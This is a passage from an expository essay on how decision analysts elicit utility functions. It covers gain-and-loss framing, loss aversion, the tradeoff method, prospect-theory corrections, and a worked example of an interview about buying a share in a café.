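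This example also helps explain why the two sides draw different conclusions from the same data. Oprea (2025), *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, points out that the comprehension questions were meant to train people, and that people made fewer errors as they went along. It also shows that among people who made no errors in training, the average valuations of mirrors were still wrong in the predicted direction, and about three-quarters of the individual deviations went that way. But such averages could come from a careless minority, or from a minority who consistently miscalculated.

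An experiment by George Wu, one of the critics, avoids the problem by asking for simple choices instead of valuations, so careless answers push the results towards an even split rather than towards the pattern. According to Data Colada, people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when they chose between lotteries, but showed no such difference with mirrors. This favours the critics. Miscalculation probably explains only part of how people treat gambles when they understand the question, though it may explain most of it when they don't.

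But people can understand a gamble and still be wrong about it. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, points out that Kahneman and Tversky never said their theory described rational tastes. In 1979 they wrote that its departures from expected utility must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". They had also based the theory partly on research on perception, so finding similar errors without risk would support it. Oprea's and Wu's experiments are evidence about whether loss aversion is a mistake, but not about which wording would reduce it.

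### Is there a true answer to get wrong?

Schlaifer rejected an assumption that both sides of this argument tend to make, that a person already has preferences, either over final positions or over gains and losses, which a good question would reveal. His 1969 textbook denied that there is any such thing as a true but unknown certainty equivalent. A woman who has never considered a gamble may have no price for it, so when she names $9,000, she is deciding what she would accept rather than reporting a figure she already had.

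Bell and colleagues, including Raiffa himself, took a similar view in 1988. They called it a "Platonic myth" that utilities exist deep down and that the analyst only has to uncover them. In their account, a person compares a few simple options, notices that some of her answers conflict, revises them, and builds a utility function "bit by bit". She then needs what they call a leap of faith to rely on it for a real decision.

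If they are right, answers about asset positions cannot be more accurate than answers about gains and losses, because neither measures a preference that existed before the question was asked. Raiffa and Schlaifer's rule then becomes advice about how to think. A person who considers her total assets may notice more of what matters to her and be more willing to stand by her answer.

People can still make mistakes while they construct their preferences. A woman may forget her pension, treat a one-in-four chance as certain, or fail to see that another combination pays $10 more. These are errors of fact or arithmetic, and she will normally correct them once someone points them out. But if she knows her assets, understands the gamble, has seen both wordings, and still wants to avoid a loss, calling her preference an illusion would only mean disagreeing with it.

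Many people will fall between these cases. When researchers showed people that they had chosen different lung cancer treatments under the survival and mortality wordings, most were inclined to change one of their answers but were not sure which. People given both sets of figures at once made choices much closer to those of people who had seen only the mortality figures, perhaps because deaths attract more attention, so showing both was not neutral either.

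The analyst's influence is therefore hard to remove. Bell and colleagues describe a Mr Johnson who cannot choose between A and C. His analyst invents an option B, and Johnson easily says that he prefers A to B and B to C, which suggests that he prefers A to C. But Bell and colleagues admit that "magic mirrors" may have led him to A, and that a different invented option might have led him just as easily to C.

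## How can an analyst ask the questions and repair the answers?

An analyst whose client gives conflicting answers can show her the conflict and let her revise them. This assumes she will recognise which answer she wants to stand by. He can instead choose questions whose distortions cancel out, but he has to know what kind of distortion to expect. Or he can adjust her answers afterwards with a model of how people choose, which helps only if the model describes how she chooses.

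### Letting the client reconsider

Raiffa called his attempts to change people's minds "therapy". In his 1985 chapter in the volume edited by Grauer and colleagues, he applied it to the choice between losing $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of losing $4,000. Of Kahneman and Tversky's 95 respondents, 92% had preferred the gamble. Raiffa's remedy was to have people judge the gamble as if the $3,000 were already gone.

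Prospect theory predicts that this should work. Suppose a woman has $50,000 and Tversky and Kahneman's median parameter values. Counting from $50,000, she finds the gamble as bad as a sure loss of about $2,530, so she prefers it to losing $3,000. Counting from $47,000, she finds it as bad as losing a further $320, so she turns it down. In total assets, her certainty equivalent drops from about $47,470 to $46,680. Someone with logarithmic utility over total assets would give about $46,770 under either wording. The new wording brings her closer to that figure by moving her reference point, but she still judges the outcomes as gains and losses.

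Someone who keeps choosing the gamble may have a good reason, as did the woman who could not afford her new car after either loss. But Raiffa pointed out that anyone who finds losing $4,000 hardly worse than losing $3,000 should also prefer a 20% chance of losing $4,000 to a 25% chance of losing $3,000, because the larger loss is less likely. Only 42% of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents preferred the 20% chance. An analyst can offer a client this second choice to test her reason without calling it a bad one.

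Raiffa gave no figures for how many people changed their minds about the loss problem, but he admitted his failures with the common ratio effect, people's tendency to switch to the larger prize when both chances of winning shrink by the same factor. He asked students to suppose that one member of a group, chosen at random, would be offered a choice the next day between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, and to say what they would choose if selected. Most said that the size of the group had not occurred to them. But the size of the group determines their overall chance of winning, so if it should not affect their choice, neither should dividing both chances by four. The argument left many students "unconvinced", and Raiffa thought they would behave as before if the choice were real.

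He also admitted that his arguments might have confused people. This is a serious worry about reconciliation, because a client who cannot answer a clever argument may give in without agreeing. Even a client who agrees may only have learned which answer the analyst prefers. Wakker and Deneffe cite evidence that clients find utility elicitation more acceptable when analysts point out their inconsistencies and encourage them to revise their answers. This is a good reason to do it, but a client can be happy with a procedure that only persuaded her to give the analyst's preferred answer.

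An analyst can reduce the risk by showing the client both wordings together, asking her to defend each answer before she changes either, and keeping his own view to himself. He can also ask the question again some weeks later in a different form. If she goes back to her old answer, the first session probably changed her answer more than her preferences.

Training the client beforehand may leave the analyst less to repair. In *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments*, Anderson and Clemen describe a three-stage procedure. The client first learns the method on tasks unrelated to her decision, using preferences the analyst supplies, so she doesn't have to work out what she wants at the same time. She then practises on a familiar decision of her own before turning to the real problem.

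The decision analysts Anderson and Clemen tried this with two managers of oyster habitats, to prevent the prominence effect, in which people give too much weight to whichever goal seems most important. The managers' answers appeared not to show the effect. The study is weak evidence that training would reduce the effect of gain and loss wording, because it involved only two people and a different bias. But the procedure takes little effort and at least separates learning the task from forming a preference.

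### Comparing two gambles

Lottery equivalents avoid the influence of a sure amount by making both options risky.

Suppose an analyst wants the utility of $60,000 on a scale from 0 at $50,000 to 1 at $70,000. He offers a 50% chance of $60,000, with $50,000 otherwise, and asks what chance of $70,000, again with $50,000 otherwise, would be equally good. If the client answers q, expected utility implies that

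0.5 × u(60,000) = q

so the utility of $60,000 is 2q. Someone with logarithmic utility should say about 27%, which gives the same 0.54 as a probability equivalent.

The calculation still uses both probabilities as stated. A woman who values money in proportion to its amount, but weights probabilities as Tversky and Kahneman's median participant did, would answer only about 13%. The analyst would record a utility of 0.26 instead of 0.50 and conclude that she enjoys risk. She overweights the small chance of $70,000 and underweights the 50% chance of $60,000, and both errors lower the recorded utility.

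### The tradeoff method

In Wakker and Deneffe's tradeoff method, the analyst avoids these errors by keeping the probabilities the same in every question and changing only the amounts.

The analyst might start by asking the decision maker what value of x₁ would make an even chance of x₁ or $40,000 as good as an even chance of $50,000 or $45,000. Her answer is the amount she must get if things go well to make up for ending with $5,000 less if they go badly. He then replaces the $50,000 with x₁ and asks the same question again to find x₂.

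Let s be the weight she gives to the better outcome and t the weight she gives to the worse one. They need not be ½, or even add up to 1. Her two answers mean that

s·u(x₁) + t·u(40,000) = s·u(50,000) + t·u(45,000)

s·u(x₂) + t·u(40,000) = s·u(x₁) + t·u(45,000)

Rearranging each equation gives

s[u(x₁) − u(50,000)] = t[u(45,000) − u(40,000)]

s[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = t[u(45,000) − u(40,000)]

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides must be equal too. Dividing by s leaves

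u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(50,000)

Going from $50,000 to x₁ therefore adds as much utility as going from x₁ to x₂, whatever s and t are. Each further question adds another step of equal utility.

The table shows the answers of two women with logarithmic utility over total assets. One weights the two outcomes equally, while the other gives the better outcome a weight of 0.42 and the worse one 0.58.

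| Weight on the better outcome | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $56,250 | $63,280 | $71,190 |
| 0.42 | $58,830 | $69,220 | $81,450 |

The second woman asks for much more each time, but both women's amounts rise by a constant percentage, about 17.7% for her and 12.5% for the first woman. A logarithmic curve produces equal percentage steps, so the analyst correctly finds the same curve for both.

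The weights have to stay constant from one question to the next. In some theories, an outcome's weight depends on whether it is the better or the worse one in its gamble, so the analyst should keep the amounts he is measuring all above, or all below, the two fixed amounts. He can use an event such as a rise in the market instead of numerical probabilities, as long as the client's view of how likely it is stays the same throughout.

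Wakker and Deneffe's participants had only a rough idea of the probabilities. In one experiment, they imagined having one of two diseases and chose between operations that would give them different numbers of years to live. The average step grew from 5.3 years at the start of the sequence to 8.4 at the end, so people valued each extra year a little less.

Some people found the questions hard. Wakker and Deneffe had to discard the answers of nine of the 54 participants, mostly because those people seemed to have misunderstood the questions. Four others gave such high answers that they could not complete the sequence. Across this experiment and a similar one about money, 16 of 81 people added the same amount every time. They may have valued each addition equally or found an easy way to get through the questions.

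An analyst can easily check the answers for consistency. If the first woman in the table is consistent, she should accept a drop from $45,000 to about $35,560 in the bad outcome in return for a rise from $50,000 to $63,280 in the good one. That rise is two steps, so she should also accept the same drop for the two-step rise from $56,250 to $71,190. If she would not, the analyst can show her the answers that conflict.

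### Why the reference point survives

The tradeoff method removes the effect of probability weights, but it still measures whatever utility curve the client is using, including any kink at her reference point.

Suppose a woman with $50,000 counts losses twice as much as gains, is otherwise indifferent to risk, and gives both outcomes equal weight. The analyst starts at $40,000 and uses $30,000 and $32,500 as his fixed amounts. If she measures gains and losses from $50,000, her answers are $42,500, $45,000, $47,500, $50,000, $55,000 and $60,000. The steps double in size at $50,000 because a dollar matters half as much to her above that point. If the wording leads her to measure from $40,000 instead, she answers $45,000, $50,000, $55,000 and $60,000, and the analyst draws a straight line. He has measured both curves accurately but still does not know which one to use.

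Probability weights can also differ between gains and losses, and if they do, they no longer cancel when the sequence crosses zero. Wakker and Deneffe therefore require all the amounts being measured to be gains, or all to be losses. This gives the analyst two separate curves whose slopes he cannot compare. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and their co-authors later extended the method to connect the curves, and in *Source‐dependence of utility and loss aversion* they measure both utility and loss aversion without assuming a particular formula for either. An analyst who uses such a method can see how large the kink is, but he and the client still have to decide whether it belongs in her utility function.

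### Correcting the answers with a model

An analyst working from a survey, for instance, may have only one set of answers and no chance to discuss them. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, proposed correcting for the biases that prospect theory describes. They recommended this only when interactive sessions are not possible.

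For a probability equivalent, the correction assumes that the person takes the sure amount as her reference point. Put the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, and let u be the utility of the sure amount. Winning the gamble then gains her 1 − u, and losing it costs her u. If she weights probabilities by w⁺ for gains and w⁻ for losses, and multiplies losses by λ, her answer p satisfies

w⁺(p)(1 − u) = λw⁻(1 − p)u

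Solving for u gives the corrected utility:

u = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p)]

Without a correction, the analyst would simply record p.

Consider the woman who asked for a two-thirds chance of $60,000, with $40,000 otherwise, to give up a sure $50,000. She counted losses double and took probabilities at face value, so λ is 2 and the formula gives

u = 0.667 / (0.667 + 2 × 0.333) = 0.50

This is right, since she is otherwise indifferent to risk. But the analyst does not know her λ or her weights. If he uses Tversky and Kahneman's medians, w⁺(0.667) is about 0.513, w⁻(0.333) is about 0.349 and λ is 2.25, so he gets 0.39. The correction reduces the error from 0.17 to 0.11, but makes her look too fond of risk instead of too cautious.

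Bleichrodt and his co-authors reported in 2001 that their proposal removed the discrepancies between probability and certainty equivalents in their experiment. A broader test, reported in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005), was less encouraging. In it, 65 economics students in Murcia valued three lengths of life in each of two states of ill health. They used five methods, one per session, with sessions at least a week apart. This allowed 60 comparisons between pairs of methods.

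| How the researchers calculated utilities | Significant differences out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with years of life valued proportionally | 44 |
| Prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's medians | 33 |
| Prospect theory with the best-fitting values | 15 |

The standard correction removed only a quarter of the inconsistencies. The last row looks much better, but some improvement was inevitable because the researchers chose those values to make the methods agree as closely as possible.

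Two of the five methods were versions of lottery equivalents, and their results did not differ significantly under plain expected utility. Correcting them with the standard medians made the results worse, because one method then gave utilities that were too high. These students seem to have overweighted small probabilities less than the medians imply. Careful questions may therefore help more than a correction based on other people's data, although two methods that agree can share an error.

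Measuring each bias in the respondents themselves is more promising. In *QALYs without bias?*, Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) compared the standard gamble with the time trade-off, which asks how many years of full health would be as good as a longer period of illness. They measured people's loss aversion, probability weights and utility for years of life, and corrected for all three. The two methods had given significantly different values for three health states, but the differences disappeared after the correction.

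Researchers are still working out when to correct answers for loss aversion. *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L*, a study of how people value health for adults and for children, uses a separate loss-aversion estimate for each. *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off* reports that correcting for both lowers the values of mild and severe health states, mainly because of loss aversion. But the right correction depends on which reference point people used, and the paper leaves open whether and how health researchers should correct for loss aversion.

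The strongest reason to hesitate before correcting a client's answer is that the analyst may overrule her. Suppose a patient would accept at most a 10% risk of death to be cured, which gives her condition a utility of 0.90. With the standard medians, the corrected utility is about 0.65, so the analyst would recommend an operation with a 15% death rate that she has just said she would refuse. The corrected utility also depends on his assumptions. It is 0.82 if he corrects only for counting losses double, and 0.71 if he assumes that she counted from death rather than from her present health.

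For a public health programme, a correction based on thousands of answers may be better than none, since nobody can interview everyone again. With a single patient, the analyst can use the corrected figure as a reason to ask more questions, but should not treat it as the patient's consent.

### What practitioners advise

Raiffa and Schlaifer wanted to remove gains and losses from the question, but later guidance does not always follow them. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, advise analysts to identify the status quo clearly, elicit utilities for gains and losses separately, and avoid sure amounts. Their approach makes the reference point explicit, which is useful if the client will think about it anyway, but it doesn't determine how much a loss should count against a gain.

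Many practitioners avoid detailed elicitation because the answers are noisy and depend on the wording. Instead, an analyst can assume a standard shape, such as an exponential utility curve, which needs only one number to describe the client's caution. The analyst can then vary that number to see whether the recommended choice changes.

Lawrence Phillips, a decision analyst for more than 50 years, takes a similar approach to disagreements of every kind. *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* (Phillips, 2025) describes a British manufacturer whose best-selling product had nearly killed a user. Its board had spent 11 months rejecting proposals to change the design. Phillips built a decision tree that favoured a new product. When board members disputed several of its probabilities and financial values, he recalculated the result with their figures. The old product would have come out ahead only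 if three changes were made together, and nobody believed all three, so the board approved the new one.

Phillips calls a model requisite when it is good enough to resolve the problem, and suggests stopping when more work on it gives people no new insights. He also insists that an analyst should never tell a client what to do. His approach differs considerably from Raiffa's therapy, though both want the client to do the thinking. When two wordings produce conflicting answers, an analyst following Phillips would calculate the decision with both sets of answers before trying to settle which is right.

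### An interview in both wordings

Suppose a woman can pay $30,000 for a share in a friend's café. A year from now, the share is equally likely to be worth $80,000 or nothing. She and the analyst first agree to count her savings and investments, less her debts, and to leave out her pension and home. By this definition, she has $100,000. If she invests, she will end the year with either $150,000 or $70,000.

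The analyst starts with a practice question about holidays, using utilities he has made up. Then he asks about an even chance of gaining or losing $20,000. She says she would give up $5,000 to avoid it, which puts her certainty equivalent at $95,000. After they have talked about other parts of the decision, he asks about an even chance of ending the year with $80,000 or $120,000, and she gives a certainty equivalent of $98,000.

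He checks whether the conflict matters before discussing it. He assumes her relative risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth, and finds she should buy the share if her certainty equivalent is above about $97,300. Her answer about totals favours buying, but her answer about changes favours keeping the money.

He writes both questions on one sheet, points out that the final amounts are the same, and asks what she was thinking of each time. She says the word "losing" made her picture throwing away $20,000, and the totals made her think about what she could still afford. He then borrows Raiffa's device. He asks her to imagine that she is already down to $80,000 and to name the sure amount that would be as good as an even chance of getting $40,000 or nothing. She says $17,500, which would bring her to $97,500. After looking at all three answers, she decides to stand by $97,500.

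He then asks a tradeoff question, in case the sure amounts influenced her. One option is an even chance of $100,000 or $90,000, and the other is an even chance of some larger amount or $80,000. If $97,500 reflects her attitude to risk, she should ask for about $113,000. If she still counts losses double from $100,000, she should ask for $120,000. She says $114,000, which fits the revised answer much better.

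With that answer, the café share is worth only about $700 more to her than keeping her money. She also says that she would hate to tell her family she had lost the money, and that she would pay $1,000 to be rid of that feeling if it happened. A cost of about $900 is enough to cancel the advantage, so she should not buy the whole share.

The analyst asks whether her friend would sell half of it. She would then end with $125,000 or $85,000, which is worth about $2,600 more to her than doing nothing, or $2,000 more after allowing for the same embarrassment. But if she counts losses double, she should refuse even this, because a possible loss of $15,000 would outweigh a possible gain of $25,000. So he describes the half share to her first as totals and then as a gain or loss, and each time asks whether she would buy it. If she says yes to both, they can stop. If she says yes to the totals but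 no to the gain or loss, he tells her that no further calculation of his can settle it for her.
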